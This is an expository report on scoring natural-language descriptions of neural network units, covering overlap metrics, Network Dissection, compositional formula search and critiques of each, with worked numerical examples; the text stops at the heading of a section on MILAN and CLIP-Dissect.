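# How Descriptions of Neurons Are Scored: Overlap, Similarity, Simulation and Their Reassessments

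## What a score for a neuron description measures

Researchers often write short descriptions of what single parts of a neural network do, such as that one neuron in an image classifier responds to dogs, or that a neuron in a language model responds to years after 2000. A score for such a description is a number meant to measure how well it matches the part's behaviour. Several scoring schemes are in use, and the same description of a neuron can get full marks under one and half marks under another.

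A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, called its activation. Neurons are the most familiar units. Others include the channels of a convolutional network, each of which applies one small filter across a whole image, and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active components out of many thousands. A description is a word, phrase or logical formula meant to express what a unit responds to. Researchers also call it an "explanation", "label" or "concept".

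Language models now write these descriptions in bulk. In 2023 a team at OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in a July 2024 blog post that its software could describe 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 for about $1,300. At that volume nobody checks each description against its unit by hand, and a wrong description reads as smoothly as a right one. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) warned that appealing but false descriptions would damage work that could one day rely on them, such as safety assessments, bias detection and model editing. Researchers also average scores over many units to compare networks.

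### Two lists of numbers

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in a single notation. Almost all of these methods compare two lists.

A score is a function of two vectors defined over a set of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, called the probing dataset. Entry aᵢ of the activation vector a is the unit's activation on input xᵢ. Entry cᵢ of the concept vector c records whether, or how strongly, the description applies to xᵢ. For example, if seven of ten raters agree that a photograph shows a dog, the photograph's entry in the concept vector for "dog" is 0.7. A higher score should mean a better description.

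This set-up assumes, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, that a description is a readable approximation of the function from an input to the unit's activation. A good description tells a reader which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Neither list includes what happens in the network after the unit becomes active.

### Four choices

Every scheme of this kind has to settle four things. One is the metric, the formula that turns the two lists into a number.

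Scoring methods also differ in who supplies the concept vector. It can come from a dataset that people have already labelled, which limits the descriptions to concepts that have labels. Human raters can instead judge each input, but each judgement costs money. A model can replace the raters. Some methods generate new inputs from the description, for example with an image generator, and count an image as fitting because its prompt contained the description.

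Scores also depend on whether each entry in the two lists stands for a whole input, a single token (a word piece that a language model reads) or a single pixel. If each entry stands for a whole sentence, the descriptions "the word dog" and "sentences that mention a dog" have the same concept vector, so every metric gives them the same score, even for a unit that is active only on the word "dog" itself. With one entry per token, their concept vectors differ. Schemes that score whole passages must still reduce many token activations to one number. Huang and colleagues use the highest activation, as do Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

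The last choice is the probing dataset. It may be the network's training data, a validation set, a collection labelled for the purpose, or a different set for each concept. It should not contain the inputs used to write the description, since a description can fit those by accident. Even a fresh dataset may mislead. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported neurons in the language model BERT for which the inputs that activated them most strongly suggested one clear meaning in one dataset and a quite different one in another.

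The score that *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses to compare a sparse language model with an ordinary dense one illustrates all four choices. GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the contexts on which it is most active, then uses only that description to classify 20 new examples as active or silent. The neuron was active on ten of them and silent on the other ten. The metric is accuracy, the concept vector comes from a model, each entry is a whole excerpt, and the probing dataset has 20 items. Averaged over 100 random neurons, the sparse model scored 0.866, a relative gain of 43 per cent over the dense model. That would put the dense model at about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The comparison between the two models is fair because the same test was used for both. The 0.866 is harder to interpret on its own, because half of the test items are active ones, skewed towards strong activations,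 whereas a sparse unit is silent on most ordinary text.

A single paper may also make the choices more than once. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores each label of an image neuron in three ways: by the neuron's mean activation on images generated from the label, by how well its activations separate those images from unrelated ones, and by the correlation between its activations on real photographs and another model's ratings of how far the label applies. The three scores use different pairs of lists as well as different formulas, so they can disagree without any of them being faulty.

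### From lists to formulas

Many metrics need yes-or-no entries, but activations are graded. Binarisation turns graded values into zeros and ones. The usual rule for activations counts a unit as active on the fraction α of inputs where its activation is highest, so α = 0.05 selects the top 5 per cent. Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule and count every activation above zero as active. For the concept vector, rounding is normally enough, so an entry of 0.5 or more becomes 1.

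After binarisation each item falls into one of four cells.

| | Description fits | Description does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Unit inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four common metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Of the items on which the unit is active, this is the share that the description fits.
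- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of the items that the description fits, this is the share on which the unit is active.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low.
- Intersection over union, or IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN). This divides the items that are both active and fitting by the items that are either.

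F1 and IoU can be computed from each other, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). They always rank descriptions in the same order, although F1 is larger except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. None of the four formulas includes true negatives.

The Pearson correlation needs no binarisation. With ā and c̄ for the means of the two lists,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² ).

The correlation between a neuron's activations and the concept vector runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the items with above-average activations are also the items to which the description applies most. Multiplying all activations by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, so the concept vector only has to match the pattern of the activations, not their size.

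### Which way precision and recall run

The definitions above treat the description as a prediction and the unit's activity as what it predicts. A false positive is an item that fits the description but does not activate the unit. Huang and colleagues define precision and recall in the same way, and so does EleutherAI, which gives the example of an SAE feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It covers every activation, so recall is high, but it also covers many uses of "stop" on which the feature is inactive, so precision is low. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall.

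One can equally treat the unit as a detector of the concept. The concept is then the fact and the unit's activity the prediction, so false positives and false negatives trade places, as do precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and note that it has led to conflicting definitions in the literature. In a 2015 study of image networks, Zhou and colleagues used "precision" for what is recall here. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use a third word, "sensitivity", for the share of texts resembling a feature's activating examples that also activate the feature. In ordinary statistics sensitivity means recall, which is correct if the feature is treated as a detector, but this measure corresponds to precision if the description is treated as the prediction.

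From here on, this report treats the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, even where the cited papers word it differently. A description that is too broad therefore has high recall and low precision, and one that is too narrow has the reverse.

### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues introduce their test of 18 metrics with a toy example that shows which descriptions score well. The probing dataset holds six photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so its binarised activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for "cat", (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "pet" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues report recall, precision and IoU. The F1 and correlation columns are calculated from the same vectors.

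| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because recall depends only on the three photographs on which the neuron is active, and all three show animals. A description as uninformative as "a picture" would also score 1. Recall takes little work to measure, because raters never have to look at inputs on which the neuron is inactive.

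Precision fails in the opposite direction. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1, because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat in the set. The formula does not count the active photographs that a narrow description leaves out, so a description that fits only active photographs scores 1, even if it fits just one.

Both kinds of error lower IoU and F1, so only "pet" gets the top score on these measures. However, a middling score does not show which kind of error caused it. Correlation also ranks "pet" first, but it is undefined for "animal", because "animal" fits all six photographs and its concept vector is therefore constant. If we add 94 photographs without animals, on which the neuron does not activate, the correlation for "animal" becomes about 0.70, while its recall, precision and IoU do not change.

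A metric can miss an error if the dataset lacks the images needed to reveal it. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" and "pet" have identical concept vectors on the remaining three photographs, and both score 1 on recall, precision and IoU.

Binarisation can also change which description scores best. Suppose the graded activations behind the example were 8, 2, 7, 0, 0 and 0. A threshold below 2 gives the table above. A threshold of 5 makes the neuron active on the two dogs only, so "dog" becomes the perfect description. "Pet" is now too broad, and its precision and IoU drop to 0.67, the same IoU that "dog" had in the table for being too narrow. Correlation on the graded values needs no threshold, and it gives "dog" 0.97 and "pet" 0.84 because the response to the cat is weak. Whether this is a "dog" neuron or a "pet" neuron depends on what the description is supposed to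 convey, and the formulas rank the two descriptions differently.

### Three claims behind one number

Readers may take a good score as support for different claims. The most modest is that the description fits the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Studies can test this by showing people those inputs and asking whether the description matches them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that the usual crowdsourced studies test only this claim and so measure only recall, because they leave out both weaker activations and inputs that fit the description but do not activate the neuron. Such a study may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a unit's top images have in common.

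A stronger claim is that the description predicts activations in general, on inputs not selected for high activation. Testing it requires inputs on which the neuron is inactive as well as inputs that fit the description. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAE features in a medical search model, five medical experts read descriptions and judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgements correlated with the actual activity at r = 0.81 and were right on 27 of 30 passages. All three errors were false negatives. The relevant feature was active on 15 of the passages, so recall was 0.80 and precision was 1.

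Those are good results under favourable conditions. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and 15 silent passages are too few to estimate precision in ordinary text. If a feature is active on one passage in a thousand and its description wrongly fits one silent passage in a hundred, then with the same recall its precision in ordinary text is about 0.07, but a sample of 15 silent passages would most likely contain no such error.

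Tian and colleagues looked directly for features that fail to activate when they should. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, without a description, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Among 1,347 features of a large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B whose automated interpretability score was at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not seem to be the reason, since human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83 per cent for further real examples. The 82 features are about 6 per cent of the total, though the study had already excluded rare features and those that did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their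 own examples. For these 82, a phrase such as "harmful requests" may describe every activation correctly and still mislead a user who relies on the feature to catch harmful requests.

The strongest claim is that the description is accurate about what the unit does inside the model. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses. A neuron may be active on all years and nothing else, yet changing its value may have no effect on the model's output about years. Comparing the activation vector with the concept vector can't settle whether the model uses the information, whatever the metric, because neither vector records the unit's effect on the rest of the model. Measuring that effect requires intervening on the activation and observing the output.

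Interventions often reveal something that the activating inputs do not suggest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest that its role is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They also compared input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 SAE features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features and complementary for 23 per cent. The output-side description was more general for another 23 per cent, and the remaining 13 per cent showed no clear relation.

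Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *From Input to Output*. They took 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests, and judged the two descriptions equivalent in only 29.3 per cent of cases. In 63.7 per cent, the meanings differed but had a recognisable link. For example, one feature is active on tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. They could not establish a link in the remaining 7 per cent, which included a feature that is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model helped sort the cases and the researchers reviewed them, but the line between "equivalent" and "linked" leaves room for judgement. The exact shares are therefore less reliable than the finding common to both studies, that a correct description of what activates a feature often does not describe what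 the feature promotes.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue more generally that descriptions drawn from activating contexts are correlational and cannot specify what changes in the computation when a feature switches on or off. They instead infer a feature's likely effects from the model's weights and check them by setting the feature to zero. Removing a feature whose weights point to a coherent group of output tokens changed the model's preference for that group's top token more than removing a comparable feature did, in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model and layer.

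A true description of a unit's role can still predict its activity poorly. EleutherAI found a feature that promotes "her", "she" and "herself" as the next word and is active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing visible in common. "This feature promotes female pronouns" is a fair description. But to predict the feature's activations from that sentence, a judge would have to guess, at every point in a text, whether the model was about to write such a pronoun.

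## Network Dissection: overlap between activations and labelled image regions

In an image network, a description of a unit can be scored by comparing where the unit is active with where the described thing appears. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this comparison. It gives every unit in a convolutional layer the best-matching label from a fixed set and scores the match by IoU. The two lists being compared have one entry per pixel, and the concept vector comes from labelled images.

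### The procedure

Bau and colleagues needed images with many kinds of concept marked in them, so they merged five existing datasets into one. The result, called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
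| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels follow the outline of what they name. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

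The scoring of a unit k then takes six steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and store the unit's activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each region of the image.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally large activations gain no advantage.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly.
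4. Mark every pixel whose enlarged value reaches Tₖ as active. This gives a mask Mₖ(x) for each image x.
5. For every concept c, with L꜀(x) as the region labelled c in image x, compute

   IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|,

   where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of the concept.

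Network Dissection sums the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing, so each pair of unit and concept gets a single IoU for the whole dataset, not an average over images. To score a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts its units detect, which they call the number of "unique detectors", so ten units labelled "dog" add one to the count.

The IoU formula passed both sanity tests that Oikarinen and colleagues later ran on 18 metrics. Network Dissection's problems come mostly from the fixed settings used with the formula and from what people conclude from the result.

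### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Whether an IoU of 0.04 is low depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. If the concept covers a share p of the pixels and the unit is active on a share q, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. If the unit's activity is independent of the concept, the two regions overlap on a share pq of the pixels, and the expected IoU is about pq / (p + q − pq).

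Suppose a concept covers 2 per cent of pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent. Even if every active pixel lies on the concept, IoU is only 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25. Chance overlap gives 0.0001 / 0.0249, or about 0.004. The cut-off of 0.04 is ten times the chance level and about a sixth of the maximum. A unit that just reaches it has 19 per cent of its active pixels on the concept (precision) and is active on about 5 per cent of the concept's pixels (recall).

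The same calculation gives very different results for rarer and commoner concepts:

| Share of pixels with the concept | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Recall needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | out of reach |

When the mask covers 0.5 per cent of pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent cannot pass the cut-off, however well it describes the unit.

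Actual rates differ from these because Bau and colleagues compute the sums for a concept only on images with at least one label from the same category. They set the threshold on the whole of Broden, so a unit may be active on much more or much less than 0.5 per cent of the pixels in that subset. If a unit is active on 2 per cent of the pixels in the images labelled for texture, a texture that covers 2 per cent of those pixels can reach an IoU of 1, and the chance level rises to 0.01. For colours the simple calculation should be nearly right, since almost every image has colour labels. The eleven colours together cover all the pixels, so a colour with average coverage takes up about 9 per cent of them and can't reach an IoU much above 0.05.

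The size of the mask therefore affects which label a unit receives. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, varied the mask size from 0.25 to 4 per cent. With larger masks, more units received generic labels such as colours and textures. A unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both labelled "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose the strict 0.5 per cent because it brings out more specific responses. However, part of the shift towards generic labels follows from arithmetic alone. A colour that covers 20 per cent of pixels can reach an IoU of 0.2 with a 4 per cent mask, but only 0.025 with the standard 0.5 per cent mask.

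### Checks with raters and rotations

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with human judgement on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise places. People had already written short phrases for its units after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. Bau and colleagues treated a unit as interpretable if workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, confirmed its phrase. For each of these units, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the regions. They did not know whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied the phrase.

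| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human phrase judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection label judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels come within 20 percentage points of the human phrases at the last layer (conv5), but trail them by 45 points at the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Broden's limited vocabulary for low-level patterns. Vocabulary may be a problem in later layers too. In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for object units at conv5 but only 39 per cent of those for texture units, even though they accepted 96 per cent of the human phrases for texture units. Some automatic labels are near misses, such as "chequered" for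 a unit that people described as "windows".

These percentages exclude units without a confirmed phrase, which make up a quarter of conv5 and about two fifths of conv1. The raters also saw only the strongest activations, so their votes measure only recall.

A separate experiment tested whether it makes sense to label single units at all. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that individual units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues multiplied the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new value was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information because the next layer can undo it exactly. If the original network computes g(f(x)), computing g(Qᵀr) from the rotated values r = Qf(x) gives the same outputs. The images, labels and cut-off stayed the same.

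The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations and reached an accuracy of 51.7 per cent, against 51.9 per cent without rotation.

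This is good evidence that the scores reflect something about the units themselves. If any mixture of activations could pass an IoU of 0.04 so long as Broden offered enough concepts, rotation would have made no difference. The remaining fifth gives a rough idea of how many concepts a set of arbitrary directions can match. But the experiment only counts matches in a layer, so it doesn't show whether "airplane" is the right description of one particular unit.

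### Objections to the cut-off, the labels and the word "detector"

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the method "impressive in its story but not in its details". He points out that Bau and colleagues never explain why they chose 0.04 as the IoU cut-off, and that even the best units they show reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and they match about a quarter of Broden's concepts. Of these units, 37 share the label "airplane".

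He is right that 0.04 has no stated justification. However, he treats an IoU of 0.3 as a match of only 30 per cent, which makes the result look worse than it is. For a concept that covers 2 per cent of pixels, 0.25 would normally be the highest possible score with the standard mask, and a unit can exceed it only if it is active on more of the relevant images than usual. This dependence on concept size is also a weakness of the method, because a reader can't tell whether an IoU of 0.06 is good without knowing how much of the dataset the concept covers.

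In their original paper, Bau and colleagues address worries about the cut-off by reporting that other values change the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on places had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) likewise argues that only the comparison between models matters, and so keeps the cut-off of 0.04 for chest X-ray networks, with eight diseases as concepts and bounding boxes as labelled regions.

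The reply is reasonable for comparisons between networks, though their ranking is less stable under other changes. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG has the most unique detectors per unit in the layer, and they admit that the plain count may favour large networks. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also gave it many more unique detectors, while its accuracy barely changed. Even a stable ranking of networks doesn't show whether a given unit deserves its label.

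Both papers acknowledge that their dependence on the label set is a limitation. A unit can score low because it has no clear meaning or because Broden has no label for what it responds to. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a unit for the corner of a room and a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would overlap only slightly with "chair". Adding labels used to require people to outline more objects. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) instead uses segmentation models to outline any concept that a user names, and reports results comparable to those with human labels on datasets that have them. The score then also depends on how well the segmentation model finds the concept.

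Another criticism is that even a high IoU would not justify calling a unit a "detector". In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tried to classify images using units from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. For each unit, they looked for the activation threshold that best separated one class of images from the rest. The units missed many images of the class, or responded to many images of other classes. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

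The disagreement is partly about what a detector is. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later paper by Bau and other co-authors, describes an airplane unit with an IoU of 0.09. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separates the two airplane classes of ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 object classes, from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else. If the two rates are equal, the unit passes the threshold on 85.6 per cent of airplane images and 14.4 per cent of other images. That is far better than chance for a unit in a network that was not trained to recognise airplanes. But there are 499 times as many other images, so only about one in 85 images above the threshold would show an airplane. If the label "airplane" is used to predict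 which images pass the threshold, its precision is 0.86 and its recall about 0.01.

Network Dissection also does not test what a unit does for the network. Freiesleben accepts that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it damages the network's handling of that concept. He cites a 2018 follow-up study by the Network Dissection team in which removing units reduced accuracy on a class by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in an extreme case. He infers from this that ResNet would probably recognise airplanes nearly as well without its 37 airplane units. This is still a guess, because if the 37 units carry similar information, the others may make up for the loss of one, and removing all of them could do much more harm. The 2020 paper offers some contrary evidence. When its researchers removed units one at a time, the four whose removal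 most damaged recognition of ski resorts had labels for things typical of ski resorts.

### Replacing the label with a formula

A single word often cannot fully describe a unit that responds to several things, so Mu and Andreas (2020) let a description combine concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT, as in "(cat OR car) AND white". They call these descriptions compositional explanations. The rest of the method is the same as Network Dissection, including the 0.5 per cent mask and IoU. *CoSy* (2024) notes that both methods need images with segmentation masks and apply mainly to convolutional units.

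There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search first computes the IoU of each concept on its own and keeps the best few. It then joins each of these to every concept in the dataset with each of the three operators, scores the new formulas, and again keeps the best few. When the formulas reach a fixed length, usually three concepts, the search returns the one with the highest IoU.

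The same IoU score is thus used both to choose the description and as evidence of its quality. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best score, because the shorter ones remain candidates. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) show a unit whose IoU rises from 0.049 to 0.169 as its description grows. The description becomes a list of sports grounds, from "bullring" and "pitch" to "badminton court", that excludes football fields and railings.

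How little a new term must contribute follows from a way of writing IoU that La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use for their own search method:

IoU = I / (N + E),

where I is the number of active pixels that fit the formula, N the number of all active pixels, and E the number of inactive pixels that fit. Suppose that we use OR to add a concept that does not overlap with the formula so far, and that it brings i active and e inactive pixels. The numerator grows by i and the denominator by e, so IoU rises whenever i / e is greater than the present IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, the new concept needs only slightly more than one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones. The unit can ignore 95 per cent of the concept's area, and adding the concept still improves the score.

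The extra terms still have some meaning. A unit that is active on 5 per cent of a concept's pixels, but only 0.5 per cent of pixels overall, responds to the concept more than usual. However, a reader who sees "tennis court" in a formula will probably expect a stronger link than this.

### Detection Accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues wanted a measure that does not automatically favour the longer description. Their measure, Detection Accuracy, is the share of images containing the described region in which the unit's active region overlaps that region. They compared the single labels of Network Dissection with formulas of three concepts on the final layers of four networks trained on places. The table gives the share of units for which each kind of description scored higher.

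| Network | IoU: formula higher | Detection Accuracy: single label higher | Detection Accuracy: formula higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 56.5% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 56.5% | 42.8% |

Makinwa and colleagues regard the even split as a sign of a more balanced evaluation. But Detection Accuracy is calculated only over images that fit the description, so it measures image-level precision, with the added condition that the two regions overlap somewhere. Like any precision score, it does not penalize a description for being too narrow.

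Detection Accuracy therefore has the opposite bias. Suppose a unit responds to the pool in 80 per cent of images that show a swimming pool, and to the lake in 60 per cent of images that show a lake. If pools and lakes are equally common and never appear together, "pool OR lake" has a Detection Accuracy of 0.7. "Pool" scores higher, at 0.8, although it leaves out a large part of what the unit does. Concepts that fill the image also have an advantage, because a single overlapping pixel counts as a success. A scene label such as "kitchen" covers the whole picture, so activity anywhere in the picture counts.

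Experiments by Makinwa and colleagues confirm that Detection Accuracy favours short descriptions. When they chose the formula with the highest Detection Accuracy from the search's shortlist, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 got a single-concept description. To evaluate these choices, they measured the network's accuracy on images that activate a unit and fit its description, then correlated that accuracy with the unit's score. For the ordinary three-concept formulas, the correlation was 0.49 with Detection Accuracy and 0.12 with IoU. For the formulas chosen by Detection Accuracy, the correlation with Detection Accuracy fell to 0.36. They concluded that Detection Accuracy should not be used to choose descriptions in this way.

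They had more success using it only to decide when to stop the search. The correlation was then 0.53, and 245 units received a single concept. For 179 of these, the researchers judged by eye that the one word summed up the longer formula. The correlations are weak evidence that one measure is better, because a network may be more accurate on images with large, obvious objects, which also make overlap easier to achieve.

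La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, recommend reporting several measures together because each has a weakness. Their measures include recall and precision under other names, which are not always used in the same way. Their "Detection Accuracy" counts pixels, and they call the version that counts images "Samples Coverage". For ResNet-18, moving from single labels to three-concept formulas raised average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, recall over pixels from 0.14 to 0.15 and precision over pixels from 0.15 to 0.18, but lowered precision over images from 0.58 to 0.53. The changes in recall and precision are small compared with the variation between units, but the rise in IoU is as large as one standard deviation. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to the longer formulas.

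### Activations below the top 0.5 per cent

Both Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe only the highest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each.

For ResNet-18, 93 per cent of the formulas for the lowest activation range were generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey", as were 37 per cent of those for the next range. Such formulas almost disappeared in the three higher ranges. In untrained networks, where activations can have no learned meaning, the search produced this kind of formula for every range. La Rosa and colleagues therefore treat these formulas as defaults that the search returns when it has nothing to find.

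Yet the lowest range, which had the least informative descriptions, had the highest average IoU, at 0.27, while the highest range had 0.09. Coverage again explains this, since low activations are common and "black OR blue OR grey" fits many pixels. If an activation range takes up 40 per cent of all pixels and a formula fits half of all pixels, chance alone gives an IoU of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. IoU values from different activation ranges are comparable only if the coverage is similar.

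At intermediate activations, many units respond to recognisable things that the standard method misses. The formulas for one unit in the study describe windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had judged 31 per cent of units to respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected all five ranges of 128 units and put the figure at about 85 per cent, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

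*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested whether a unit's lower activations affect the network's predictions by masking activations and measuring how far the predictions shifted. Masking the narrow top range changed the predictions about as much as masking the wider ranges from the clustering. Wider ranges contain more activations, so each one may have less effect, but the predictions do not depend on the highest activations alone. A description that fits the top 0.5 per cent perfectly can therefore leave out much of what the unit contributes.

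### Searching for the best formula

Beam search discards most formulas early, so it may miss the one with the highest IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula among those of limited length that grow by one concept at a time. For every partial formula, their algorithm calculates an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that any continuation could reach. It drops a partial formula when its upper limit falls below the highest lower limit found for any other. They estimate that an exhaustive search would take about 400 million hours, while their algorithm took about 1.6 hours per unit on Broden, roughly the same as ordinary beam search.

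On Broden, beam search had missed the optimal formula for 9 per cent of units in ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. In most of these cases the optimal formula contained different concepts. But using the optimal formula raised the average IoU for these units only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet.

Guaranteed search thus removes the risk of missing the highest-scoring formula, but it exposes another source of error. If formulas with different concepts differ by only 0.002 in IoU, the score gives little reason to choose one over another, and a small change in the images could reverse their order. In DenseNet, the gain is also just enough to raise the average above the old cut-off of 0.04.

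Formulas with different meanings can even have the same IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a unit for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't be used to test that part of the claim. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, for which the dataset does have test images. Both formulas cover exactly the same pixels, so their IoU is the same.

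## MILAN and CLIP-Dissect: mutual information and similarity to a reference label

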